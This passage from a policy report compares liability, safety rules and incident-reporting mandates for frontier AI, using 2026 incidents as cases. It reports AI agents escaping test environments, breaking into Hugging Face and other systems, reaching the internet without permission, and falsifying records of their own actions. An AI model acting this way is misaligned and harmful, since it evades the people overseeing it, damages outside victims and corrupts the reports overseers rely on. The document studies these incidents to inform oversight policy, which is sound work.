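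A request is also more likely to succeed if it demands little of the company. Altman matched Amodei's promise of outside evaluators almost at once, whereas neither company stopped developing stronger models. Letting evaluators in has drawbacks, including the risk that they find something embarrassing, but it does not drive customers to a rival. Some of the White House scores fit this pattern, with full marks for describing a model's abilities and low marks for sharing information with the government. Someone planning a campaign can therefore ask for the least demanding step that would reveal new facts, since those facts may make the next request harder to refuse.

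Pressure is strongest when a law is likely soon, because conceding then costs a company less. Suppose a safeguard costs a developer 10 a year. If no law is likely, conceding now means paying 100 over ten years while rivals pay nothing. If the developer expects a law to require the safeguard from everyone in six months, conceding now costs it only the 5 it would have saved by waiting, and may earn it some influence over the law's wording. This makes OpenAI's request in August for a stronger SB 53 easier to understand.

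## Matching the instrument to the fault in the incentives

Anyone who thinks moral pressure won't be enough has to choose what the law should do instead. A safety rule tells companies which precautions to take before anything goes wrong. Liability leaves the precautions to the companies and makes them pay for the harm they cause. Economists have long compared the two, and their reasons for preferring one or the other are a good place to start. Some faults in incentives, however, need a different remedy.

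### Four tests for rules and liability

In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1983), an economist at Harvard Law School, proposed choosing between liability and regulation by asking who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run. Liability works well when companies know more than the state, because each can choose the precautions that fit its circumstances. It works badly when a company couldn't pay or would probably escape a lawsuit, because the company then ignores part of the harm. Shavell concluded that liability suits typical accidents, while serious hazards to health or the environment call for direct rules.

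Shavell put the trade-off into mathematical form in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983). Society wants each company to choose the spending on care, x, that minimises:

x + p(x)h

Here p(x) is the chance of an accident at that level of spending, and h is the harm it would do. A company that faces only liability minimises something else:

x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)

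A company that causes harm might not be sued, and if it is, it can lose no more than it owns. It therefore spends too little on safety when a lawsuit is uncertain or the harm would exceed its assets. A regulator can require more spending, but it can't see how much harm each company could cause. It has to set one standard for everyone, which is too strict for the safer companies and too lax for the more dangerous ones.

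Suppose an accident would do $100 million of harm at one developer and $4.9 billion at another, and both could pay for the harm. Each developer's chance of an accident is 1 divided by the number of millions it spends on precautions, so spending $10 million reduces the chance to 10%. Ideally, the safer developer would spend $10 million and the more dangerous one $70 million, and precautions and expected harm would together cost $160 million. A regulator that can't tell them apart does best by making both spend $50 million, which brings the total to $200 million. If the developers are instead liable for the harm but have only a 25% chance of being sued, they spend $5 million and $35 million, and the total is also $200 million.

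Combining the two is better. If the state requires only $10 million from everyone and keeps liability, the more dangerous developer still spends $35 million and the total falls to $195 million. Shavell shows that a lighter rule combined with liability usually works better than either one alone. The exceptions are when liability already works perfectly and when it is too weak to add anything. For example, with a 4% chance of a lawsuit, the state would do best to go back to the $50 million rule.

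### Applying the tests to frontier AI

Developers know more about their models than regulators do. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) adds that they learn it earlier, and that some of their expertise is hard to pass on even if the law requires them to share information. This favours liability, but *Certified Safe* (2024), which makes the case for government approval of frontier AI, argues that the possible harms are too unpredictable for liability to make developers take full account of them. The attack on Hugging Face gives some support to both views, since OpenAI had the evidence and its staff still missed the danger. A regulator that collects reports from every developer could also learn things that no single developer knows. Shavell extended his model to cover this situation and found that a rule could correct for companies that underestimated the risk.

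Whether a developer could pay depends on the size of the accident. With $131 billion on hand, Anthropic could compensate the victims of most hacks. But Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* describes a scenario in which an AI system kills a million people. Even at $1 million per victim, the damages would be more than seven times Anthropic's cash, and a company already certain to go bankrupt has no financial reason to prevent even greater harm. Gabriel Weil, a legal scholar who wants liability to be the centrepiece of AI governance, proposes that courts award punitive damages after smaller accidents that came close to such a disaster. Weil (2024) concedes in *The limits of liability* that this won't work for a disaster that comes without warning.

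People disagree most about lawsuits. Hugging Face noticed the attack and kept records, but some of the organisations that Claude models entered noticed nothing. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) point out in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* that the victim of a cyberattack may never learn that the attacker used AI to write the malware. Weil doubts that anyone could successfully sue over harms such as election interference, because the chain of causes is too long. The European Commission withdrew a directive meant to give people harmed by AI the same protection as people harmed by other technologies, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*.

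In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) has the opposite worry, that people will sue whichever company has the most money. Manus, an AI agent from a Chinese start-up, ran on models from Anthropic and Alibaba. If a business used it in a way that hurt someone, Anthropic would be the easiest target for an American lawsuit, however little it had to do with the harm. Ball compares AI to electricity and the telephone network, whose providers aren't liable for crimes their customers commit. The comparison doesn't extend to the incidents of 2026, in which the developers or their evaluators were running the models themselves. More than a year before those incidents, Ball had accepted that OpenAI should probably be liable if one of its models escaped from a test and defrauded strangers.

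Liability can also cost less to enforce than regulation, because a regulator has to check companies whether or not they harm anyone, while a court acts only after harm. Shavell (2012), in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*, identifies this as a basic advantage of *negligence*, the form of liability in which a company pays for harm only if it took less than reasonable care. If 1,000 companies each have a 1% chance of causing harm in a year, a regulator has 1,000 companies to inspect and the courts have about ten cases. The advantage is much smaller for frontier AI, because there are only a handful of developers to inspect.

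Lawsuits are also an expensive way to compensate people. Ball cites estimates that victims receive about half of what American defendants pay, compared with 85% under a federal scheme for vaccine injuries. The lawyers' share does not weaken deterrence, since the defendant pays it too. *Strict liability* makes a company pay however careful it was. In an abstract posted on LexBlog, Mark Geistfeld, a law professor at New York University, argues that it would often compensate people whose health insurance already covers them, and that customers would pay for the duplicate cover through higher prices.

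A developer may therefore need to face liability for one danger and rules for another. Liability works fairly well for a break-in during a test if the victim notices it and can identify the developer. It works badly for untraceable harm and very large disasters, so those need rules set in advance.

### Pairing each fault with an instrument

Shavell's tests help policymakers choose between rules and liability, but some faults have other causes, such as an inspector who needs the developer's goodwill. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, advise policymakers to identify, as precisely as possible, the harm and who is best placed to prevent it. One way to do this is to take a real decision that went wrong and ask what would have changed it.

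Liability would have done little about Google's seven weeks of silence over its model's break-ins, because by Google's account there was no harm to sue for. A duty to report would have applied directly. More disclosure would not have helped with Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause, because outsiders already knew about it. The company's stated reason was that its rivals would carry on, so that case calls for a rule that binds the rivals too.

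| Fault | Instrument | What it can't fix |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden information: the developer knows about a danger and outsiders don't | Compulsory incident reports, or outside audits | Reports miss what nobody inside has noticed, audits miss what the tests can't detect, and neither makes anyone act |
| Unpaid harm: outsiders bear the loss | Liability, backed by insurance | Harm that nobody can trace, or that exceeds both the developer's assets and its insurance |
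| Dependent checker: the developer chooses, pays or admits its own inspector | A change in who appoints and pays the inspector | A shortage of skilled inspectors, or of methods that would reveal the danger |
| Silenced staff: employees lose by raising a concern | Legal protection and rewards for whistleblowers | Dangers that no employee has seen, and colleagues' disapproval |
| A race: a careful company loses business to its rivals | A minimum standard that binds all of them | Rivals outside the law's reach, and dangers the standard leaves out |

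A minimum standard also needs enforcement. In the two-company game, both companies would be better off under a rule that requires care, but either could still gain 29 by secretly breaking it. The expected penalty for cheating has to exceed that gain, so somebody must be able to detect the cheating.

Weil describes two problems that liability handles badly and that the other instruments in the table do not fully solve. First, spillovers cause a shortage of safety research, for which Weil suggests prizes and other public subsidies. Second, governments that build or use AI are often immune from lawsuits, and their officials respond more to political pressure than to financial loss.

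### How the instruments depend on one another

Liability depends on evidence of who caused the harm, and insurers need to know how often such harm occurs. Schwarcz and Wolff use cyber insurance to show what happens without that information. Most early policies covered only breaches of personal data, because state laws made companies report those, which gave insurers some figures. Companies did not have to report ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment. Claims for these attacks surged in 2019 and 2020, which surprised insurers, and they doubled or tripled many customers' premiums. Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that AI laws should begin with reporting.

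Insurance in turn depends on liability. *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (Institute for Law & AI, 2025) comments on a draft by California's experts and criticises it for suggesting that insurance alone would make companies bear the cost of their risks. A company that nobody can sue has little to insure against. Even with liability, a judgment-proof company won't choose to buy cover for losses it could never pay, so Trout argues that the law has to require the cover.

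Safety standards can make negligence cases easier to decide. Arbel (2026) argues in *Catalytic Regulation* that once some developers have established good practices, those practices can serve as a benchmark for reasonable care.

But liability can also discourage reporting. Some General Motors employees took no notes at safety meetings, and according to Schwarcz and Wolff, the lawyers whom insurers send to oversee the investigation of a cyberattack sometimes don't want anyone to record which safeguards were missing. Suppose a developer discovers a break-in that outsiders have a 10% chance of finding on their own. Reporting it would cost $50 million in damages, while staying silent has an expected cost of $5 million. SB 53 limits its fines to $1 million, but a fine for concealment would have to exceed $450 million to make reporting cheaper, because the developer would have only a 10% chance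 of paying it.

Whistleblower rules can narrow this gap. If employees could safely report the break-in and the chance of discovery rose to 60%, a fine of about $34 million would be enough. A legislature could instead stop courts from using a company's report as evidence against it. That would give companies less reason to stay silent, but it could also weaken victims' cases.

### The case against intervening

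Courts and regulators make mistakes, and a mistake can stop something useful. Ball fears that a jury with no expertise could set the first standard for AI development from one unusual case, and that a single bad ruling could set the United States back months in its competition with China. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2009), in *Litigation and Regulation*, argue that replacing some lawsuits with rules can protect valuable activity from the courts' errors. Ball would protect developers who meet the standards of a licensed private body from lawsuits over their customers' misuse. Victims would give up some of their claims in return for precautions that may not be adequate.

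Compliance costs can favour large companies. An audit costing $10 million a year would take 20% of the revenue of a start-up that earns $50 million, but only about 0.015% of Anthropic's annualised third-quarter revenue. A large legal department can also keep track of legislation more easily than a small one. State lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, according to Curl and Rozenshtein, on subjects from deepfakes to biased decisions.

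The usual reply is to exempt smaller developers, as state laws do with their computing threshold. Ball warns that a threshold set for today's frontier will catch smaller companies as the technology advances, and that some early thresholds would have missed *reasoning models*, which owe much of their ability to a later stage of training. Ball would regulate the largest companies instead of particular models. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recommends a way to update thresholds or replace the measure. Either approach would protect most start-ups, but developers and others could lobby a regulator that has the power to revise its rules. Professions that compete with AI, for example, could ask for a rule that a licensed human must check its work.

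A law can also freeze standards before anyone knows what good ones look like. Arbel points out that scores on many safety tests rise as models become more capable in general, so a law that required a high score might reward capability instead of safety. Arbel prefers to begin with tax credits and other rewards, which would help develop better standards for later laws. But a tax credit also needs some definition of safety work, and companies could relabel ordinary research to qualify. The concern about freezing standards applies most to detailed technical requirements and much less to incident reporting and whistleblower protection, which don't require the state to know how to make a model safe. The California experts warn that early choices about a technology can be hard to reverse, so waiting to regulate has a similar danger.

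The last objection is that developers will move their work to countries with weaker laws. Arbel replies that access to a large market can matter more than location. When the United States offered tax advantages for energy-efficient products, Korean appliance makers, Japanese carmakers and Chinese solar-panel producers redesigned their products to qualify. The same approach could work for AI models that foreign developers want to sell to Americans.

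It would do less about a model that escapes during a test abroad, because the developer may not be selling the model. Victims could sue at home, but Weil notes that they may struggle to collect if the developer has few assets there. Weil suggests treaties under which countries enforce one another's judgments, but a country that attracts developers by shielding them from liability would have little reason to sign.

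## Designing a reporting mandate

Schwarcz and Wolff would begin AI legislation with reporting because courts and insurers can do little about incidents they never hear of. A reporting mandate is a law that requires a company to tell the government, and sometimes the public, about certain events. Its drafters must decide which events count, who must report them and how soon, who may read the reports, and what a company loses by not reporting. California had made all these choices in SB 53 before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, but state officials concluded that the attack fell below the law's threshold.

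### What older reporting systems achieved

After the Bhopal gas leak of 1984, Congress created the Toxics Release Inventory. From 1987, American factories with at least ten full-time employees had to estimate their yearly releases of any of about 300 chemicals that they handled above a set amount. The government published the estimates under each factory's name. The law did not limit the releases, but the reported total for the original chemicals fell by almost half between 1988 and 1999.

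Investors seem to have applied some of the pressure. In *Pollution as News* (1995), James Hamilton found that companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in market value on the day the first figures came out in 1989. In *Information as Regulation* (1997), Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen found that the 40 companies whose shares fell most later cut their emissions more than other companies in their industries.

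Pollution probably fell less than the reports showed. Factories estimated their own releases, and in 2006 Scott de Marchi and Hamilton compared the reports with readings from government air monitors, which did not always show the same improvement. A factory could also stop reporting a chemical by handling just under the threshold amount. Lori Bennear calculated in 2008 that this might explain up to 40% of the apparent decline in Massachusetts.

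A study of drinking water gives cleaner evidence because it has a comparison group. Since the late 1990s, American water suppliers have had to give customers a yearly report on contaminants and violations. Suppliers serving more than 10,000 people must mail it, while smaller ones can use cheaper methods such as a newspaper notice. In *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"* (2008), Bennear and Sheila Olmstead followed 517 Massachusetts suppliers from 1990 to 2003. They found that the duty to mail reports reduced the larger suppliers' violations by 30% to 44%, and their more serious health violations by 40% to 57%. Regulators already received the test results, so the improvement came from telling customers. Large suppliers may also have improved for reasons that didn't apply to smaller ones, and the study covers only one state.

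Aviation took a different approach. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a hill near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same landing instructions and narrowly missed the same hill. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning TWA's. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme in 1975. NASA took it over the next year because pilots did not trust the FAA, which could suspend their licences.

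NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System is voluntary and confidential. Analysts read each report, remove the names and send out warnings. If a pilot reports a mistake within ten days, the FAA does not fine the pilot or suspend their licence for it. This immunity excludes deliberate violations, crimes and accidents, and the pilot must not have committed another proven violation in the previous five years. The system has received more than two million reports and now gets roughly 100,000 a year. Nobody knows how many accidents it has prevented, and because reporting is voluntary, analysts can't tell from the number of reports whether a type of mistake is becoming more common.

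An AI law needs to encourage better behavior, as publishing names did for factories and water suppliers, and open reporting, as removing names did for pilots. It can't easily do both with the same report.

### How the AI rules compare

SB 53 was the model for New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. The European Union wrote its rule separately, in Article 55 of its AI Act, and a voluntary Code of Practice adds the details.

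| | Models covered | Usual deadline | Who receives the report | Maximum fine | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **California, SB 53** | Over 10^26 operations | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| **New York, RAISE Act** | Over 10^26 operations | 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 1 January 2027 |
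| **Illinois, SB 315** | Over 10^26 operations | 72 hours | The state emergency agency and the attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 1 January 2027 |
| **EU, Article 55** | Generally over 10^25 operations | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code | The European AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 |

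All three states also give a developer 24 hours to alert a suitable authority if it discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the bill's text in the AGORA database of AI laws, limits fines to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, as do the other two states' laws. A smaller frontier developer therefore has to report but faces no fine under these laws if it doesn't.

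The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires developers to have a published safety framework and an outside audit only from 1 January 2028. It sets no separate start date for incident reports, so developers must report incidents from 1 January 2027, when the Act takes effect.

The Act's computing threshold, as cited by the law firm Taylor Wessing, is a tenth of the American one. The Code's reporting deadlines depend on the type of harm, according to the text on ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu. A developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights.

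### Why California's definition missed the attack

SB 53 defines a critical safety incident as any of four events:

1. Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or takes them without permission, and this leads to death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. A catastrophic risk is one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.
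3. A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A frontier model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such deception don't count.

The Hugging Face attack meets only the first part of several of these descriptions. OpenAI lost control of its agents, but nobody was hurt. The catastrophes the law covers include unsupervised cyberattacks, but nothing suggests that this one caused close to $1 billion in damage.

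The fourth description comes closest. Some of the agents falsified the records of their own actions, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*. The test was designed to provoke hacking, so the exception for tests of deception may not apply. But OpenAI would still have had to decide that the deception showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and a company could honestly decide either way. The law also covers only models above the computing threshold, and OpenAI hasn't publicly confirmed that the prototype mainly responsible was above it.

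The New York and Illinois laws would have produced the same result because their definitions copy California's. New York's earlier definition, in the version of the RAISE Act that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, counted a model acting without a user's request if this gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. OpenAI could have disputed the evidence, but the definition did not require an injury. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) replaced this definition with California's. AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments (S 8828)* dates the governor's signature to 27 March 2026, less than four months before the attack.

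New York can still close the gap without another vote. Its new office has the power to add reporting requirements that promote safety and transparency. That power looks broad enough to cover incidents like this one, although a developer might challenge such a rule in court.

### Why the European duty was uncertain

OpenAI did report the attack to the European AI Office. LawAI doubts that this proves the European rule works, because a lawyer could have argued that OpenAI didn't have to report it.

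The Act defines a serious incident by its results: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. Only harm to property could plausibly apply to Hugging Face, and lawyers seem to understand that as damage to physical objects, which may exclude data. The European law sets no monetary threshold for such harm. California's law expressly counts intangible property but sets a threshold of $1 billion.

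The definition fits badly because legislators wrote it for AI products with a particular purpose, such as a system that screens job applicants, and added rules for general models later. The European Commission has tried to fix this with guidelines that also count serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks. LawAI argues that this covers attacks by a model as well as attacks on one, since the guidelines also mention a model copying its own weights out of secure storage. The Code, which OpenAI signed, supports this reading, but neither the Code nor the guidelines bind a court.

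A second doubt is which models the Act covers. It applies mainly to models on the EU market, and OpenAI never meant to sell the prototype. But GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved, and OpenAI released it on 9 July, while the incident was under way. LawAI concludes that Sol's involvement probably brought the incident within the Act, and that a useful report then had to include the prototype. An attack by unreleased models alone might not have been reportable.

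### Choosing events that people can recognise

LawAI's main proposal for California is to list events that a developer can observe and require a report whether or not they cause harm. The list includes unauthorized access to unreleased weights, a model bypassing its developer's controls, a cyberattack that a model carries out on its own, and damage to critical infrastructure. It also includes any death, serious injury or substantial property damage to which a model materially contributes in certain dangerous areas, such as biological weapons.

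The Hugging Face attack would have qualified on two grounds, as a cyberattack and as an escape from controls. The discovery in late May that OpenAI's agents were reaching the internet without permission would probably have qualified too, in which case the state might have heard about the problem more than a month before the attack.

LawAI would also tie the duty to the developer instead of the model, so a frontier developer would have to report incidents involving any of its general-purpose models, including those still in training. This is sensible because developers keep finding ways to get more ability from less computing, and a dangerous model may soon be trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. The state could add other reportable events by regulation, which would let it react faster than the legislature can.

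The weakness of the list is its phrase about getting round controls, which arguably covers an agent that finds another way to open a blocked web page. The number of reports would still be manageable if the legislature confined the phrase to controls that keep a model inside its test environment or under observation. Even if each of five developers reported 100 such events a year, the state would get about ten reports a week.

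Governor Newsom's experts also recommended wider incident reporting in their November report. Governor-elect Becerra has promised to work with legislators to put "full incident reporting" into law, according to CalMatters. The law's effect will depend on whether the new definition of an incident still requires harm.

### Whether near misses count

The case for reporting near misses is that they are more common than accidents and often have the same causes. If a developer's agents escape 100 times a year and 2% of the escapes do serious harm, a law that requires reports only of serious harm produces two reports. Reports on the other 98 escapes could have revealed the same broken safeguard earlier.

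California's lawsuit against OpenAI suggests that many such events may not be made public. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the state claims that OpenAI had admitted more than 80 losses of control to investigators but had publicly disclosed only 27 by the time of the filing on 16 November. If both figures count the same kind of event, OpenAI had publicly disclosed at most about a third of them.

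No court has tested these claims, but the gap between the figures shows how much more a state can learn by demanding answers than by waiting for a company to publish them. The larger figure does not mean 80 successful attacks. The gap also does not show that OpenAI broke a reporting law, since SB 53 probably covered few of the episodes, if any.

One episode in the complaint shows why harmless events are worth reporting. On 20 September, after OpenAI had tightened its security, an agent allegedly escaped during training and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the training did not stop automatically and continued for another two hours until people intervened. The same delay would matter a great deal if a future agent did something more harmful.

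None of the four rules requires a separate report of a near miss. The Code covers data on near misses only as background to a serious incident. LawAI would require developers to report near misses and anything else they believe bears materially on public safety, public health or national security. A state could rarely prove that a company secretly held a different opinion, so this part of the duty would be close to voluntary. The aviation system works because people are confident that a report won't be used to punish whoever sent it, and this part of the duty would need the same confidence.

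### Who receives the report, and how soon

NASA's role suggests separating the body that learns from reports from the one that punishes. California partly does this, because the Office of Emergency Services receives the reports and only the attorney general can seek a fine. In New York, the office that receives the reports must consider passing them on to the attorney general. Illinois sends them directly to its attorney general. Sending reports directly may speed up enforcement, but it will also make a company's lawyers more cautious about reporting anything doubtful.

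All three states also let members of the public report an incident, which could help when the victim notices first, as Hugging Face did. But the agencies are required to review only the developers' reports. None of the three laws requires a developer to notify the victim, which is surprising given that some victims of the 2026 break-ins had not noticed them.

California's November report proposes cutting the usual deadline from 15 days to 48 hours. The shorter deadline would have made no difference once OpenAI knew its agents were responsible, because OpenAI publicly admitted the attack the next day.

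If the alert of 27 June had been reportable, a 15-day deadline would have expired on 12 July, at the peak of the attack, and a 48-hour deadline on 29 June, nine days before the core of the attack began. The shorter deadline would have mattered, provided that OpenAI's staff recognised the alert as an incident and the state read the report quickly and knew what to do.

The starting point of the deadline also matters. California counts from the day a developer discovers an incident, so a company might put off concluding that one has happened. New York and Illinois count from when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that one has happened, which makes delay harder to justify.

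Early reports contain mistakes. OpenAI's first explanation of its agents' motive, for example, lasted only five weeks. The Code therefore asks for reports in stages. The first covers basic facts such as the dates, the victims and the model involved. Updates follow at least every four weeks, and a final report analysing the causes is due within 60 days of the developer resolving the incident. The three American states ask for a short description and make any later correction optional. A 48-hour deadline without a compulsory follow-up would give California faster reports but might leave their mistakes uncorrected.

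### Who may read it

SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law. The public gets only a yearly summary without names, starting in January 2027. Equivalent summaries begin in 2028 in New York and by January 2029 in Illinois. Confidentiality protects trade secrets and keeps details of weak security away from attackers, but it removes the public pressure that worked on factories and water suppliers. Even without names, readers may often be able to guess which developer a summary describes, because there are so few frontier developers.

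One solution is for the state to publicly name the developer when a model has harmed an outsider, after allowing time to repair the weakness, but to keep near misses confidential. Companies would still have a reason to avoid harm, and less reason to hide near misses. They would also have a reason to report harm as a near miss, so someone outside the company would have to be able to check their reports.

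Other developers need the information most urgently. SB 53 allows the state to share reports with the governor, the legislature, the federal government and suitable state agencies, but not with developers exposed to the same failure. The TWA crash shows that people can die when a warning doesn't reach others facing the same hazard. Anthropic searched its own records for break-ins only after OpenAI's public admission. LawAI proposes letting the state send confidential alerts to other developers and publish anonymised findings as they arise. This may be its cheapest useful proposal, because the state would already have the reports.

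### What protection the reporter gets

A company that reports an incident may be giving evidence to people who want to sue it. The Code states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but that doesn't stop anyone from using the facts in it. LawAI suggests that the EU could go further and protect those who report incidents from penalties, as is done in aviation. A milder option is for the AI Office to announce that it will treat developers who report all their incidents as acting in good faith, and will focus on monitoring rather than punishing them.

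The aviation bargain doesn't fit AI companies exactly. A pilot mainly fears losing a licence, which the FAA can promise not to suspend. An AI company may care more about damages and lost customers, which a regulator can't control. The FAA's promise also excludes accidents, so the closest equivalent would be to waive fines for near misses that a developer reports promptly and did not cause deliberately. A limit on repeat offences, like the five-year condition for pilots, would keep a company from using reports to avoid fines for the same carelessness again and again.

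Aviation has another rule that may suit AI better. When the National Transportation Safety Board investigates a crash, people suing for damages cannot use the board's conclusions as evidence, but they can use the underlying facts. A similar rule would let a developer give the state a frank analysis of its own mistakes, while victims could still use the facts to make their case.

### Who may investigate

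A report is of limited use if the state can't ask questions about it. SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to review reports but doesn't authorise it to demand a technical investigation or a follow-up. The attorney general has general powers to investigate, through which California learned of more than 80 incidents.

LawAI's proposal would let the office compel records and testimony, order a developer to investigate particular questions, examine its systems with outside experts and publish the findings. Developers would have to preserve evidence for five years. After the Hugging Face attack, an agency with such powers could have examined the decision of 27 June, which OpenAI left outside its investigators' remit. The agency would also need staff who can understand the evidence, and hiring them in competition with AI companies would be expensive.

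### The penalty for silence

The American fines are tiny for the largest companies. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in $1 million in about eight minutes. The EU maximum is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (RiskTemplate, 2026), so a company with that revenue could be fined about $2 billion. But the Commission could not begin enforcing the rules until 2 August 2026 (ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025), which was after the Hugging Face attack.

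Fines can add up if a company hides many incidents. Failing to report 50 of them could cost up to $50 million in California. Illinois and New York set the maximum at $3 million for each violation after the first, so the total in either state could reach $148 million. That is still far below the fine of more than $450 million needed in the earlier example to make a company report a single break-in. Victims can't add to the pressure by suing under the New York or Illinois reporting law itself. The insurance publisher IRMI notes in its guide to New York's RAISE Act that the law creates no private right of action.

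The fines also do not grow with time, so a developer gains little under these laws by reporting a month late instead of a year late, although a court could consider the delay when judging how serious the violation was. The law behind the Toxics Release Inventory originally allowed fines of up to $25,000 a day for each violation, so a company that went 90 days past the deadline without reporting could owe $2.25 million. New York and Illinois already charge $1,000 a day for failing to file a registration statement. They could also impose daily fines, at a much higher rate, for failing to report incidents.

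### How a mandate can fail

A company can interpret its reporting duty narrowly. In May 2026, OpenAI's agents flooded RubyGems, a library of shared software, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' passwords and other credentials. LawAI reports that OpenAI did not tell the AI Office about the incident, and has not said whether it reported a June break-in at an Australian government health website. OpenAI may have believed that it had no duty to report them. A mandate that lists the observable events a company must report would leave less room for that belief, and clearer guidelines from the AI Office could do much the same in Europe.

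A more serious danger is that companies stop looking for incidents. Suppose a monitoring system costs a developer $2 million a year, saves it $5 million by catching faults early and finds ten incidents. Without a reporting law, the developer gains $3 million by monitoring. If the law makes each report cost it $500,000 in legal fees and lost business, monitoring loses $2 million and the developer does better to switch it off, which would leave everyone knowing less about incidents than before the law. The state could prevent this by keeping the cost of each report below $300,000, or by making monitoring compulsory. LawAI proposes a duty to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, which someone would then have to inspect.

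SB 53 already creates a version of this problem. Large developers must regularly send the state summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. But they decide which assessments to make, so a developer that examines its internal use less closely has less to report. LawAI would replace these summaries with compulsory quarterly reports on each type of catastrophic risk, and require an update within 24 hours if a risk rose substantially.

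Finally, companies may protect themselves by reporting everything. Banks, for example, are legally required to report suspicious transactions. In *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011), the economist Előd Takáts showed that when fines for missing a suspicious transaction are too high, banks report so many harmless ones that investigators can't tell which matter. So raising the penalty for not reporting can make reports less useful, especially if the definition of what must be reported is vague.

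Suppose 20 serious AI incidents happen in a year and an agency can examine 200 reports properly. A narrow law brings in 50 reports, which include five of the serious incidents, and the agency examines them all. A broad law brings in 2,000 reports, which include all 20. If the agency picks 200 of these at random, it can expect to examine only two of the serious incidents. If a standard form lets it first narrow the 2,000 to 400 that include 18 of the serious incidents, it can expect to examine nine. Ziosi and colleagues include how to sort incident reports among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for years. The form deserves as much care as the definition of a reportable incident, and should collect facts that staff can sort quickly, such as whether a model left its test environment, whether it reached anyone else's systems and whether it is still running.

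## Setting liability and insurance rules

The state can learn what went wrong from an incident report, but the victim still bears the loss. Liability and insurance rules can shift that loss to the developer, giving it a reason to prevent accidents. The strength of that incentive depends mostly on how much the developer owns and whether its insurer can tell careful work from careless work.

### Negligence, strict liability and public nuisance

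In a negligence case, the victim has to show that the company took less than reasonable care and that this caused the harm. The American judge Learned Hand expressed the test as a formula in a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose. A company is negligent if it skips a precaution whose cost, B, is less than the chance of harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L. In the two-company game, being careful costs a company 30 in revenue, while going fast adds a 1% chance of 5,000 in harm, or 50 on average. Since 30 is less than 50, going fast is negligent under Hand's formula.

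Real courts rarely have such figures. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that few precedents show how careful AI companies have to be, or whether the developer or the user pays when an agent does damage. American courts also tend to reject negligence claims for purely financial losses. In 2019 California's Supreme Court rejected claims from businesses that lost trade, but suffered no property damage, after a huge gas leak near Los Angeles. A company that spends weeks cleaning up after a break-in could have its claim rejected for the same reason.

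Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes even if it took every reasonable precaution. American courts apply this rule to defective products and to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting. The court doesn't have to judge the company's precautions, and the company has to account for accidents that happen despite careful work. For example, a test might be worth $300,000 to a developer and have a 0.1% chance of doing $500 million of harm despite every reasonable precaution, so the expected harm is $500,000. A careful developer would run the test under a negligence rule, because it would owe nothing, but would cancel it under strict liability. Canceling is the better outcome unless the test would also have taught other people something worth more than $200,000.

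AI doesn't fit easily into the existing categories of strict liability. Haykel (2025) points out in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* that American courts have typically treated software as a service rather than a product. A research prototype that the developer never sells is even harder to fit into these categories.

A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right that the public shares, such as the use of a road or a river. A government can sue without finding every victim, and can ask a court to stop the activity before it does worse damage. So a developer facing a nuisance claim benefits less when some victims never notice a break-in. Courts disagree about how broadly public nuisance applies. In 2019 three companies agreed to pay $305 million to settle a nuisance case that ten Californian cities and counties had brought over lead paint in homes. Two years later, Oklahoma's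 Supreme Court threw out a $465 million nuisance judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioid painkillers.

### When the company can't pay

In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), Shavell examined judgment-proof companies, which could owe more than they own. These companies take too little care and engage in risky activities too readily. They also have little reason to buy full liability insurance, because part of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on the victims.

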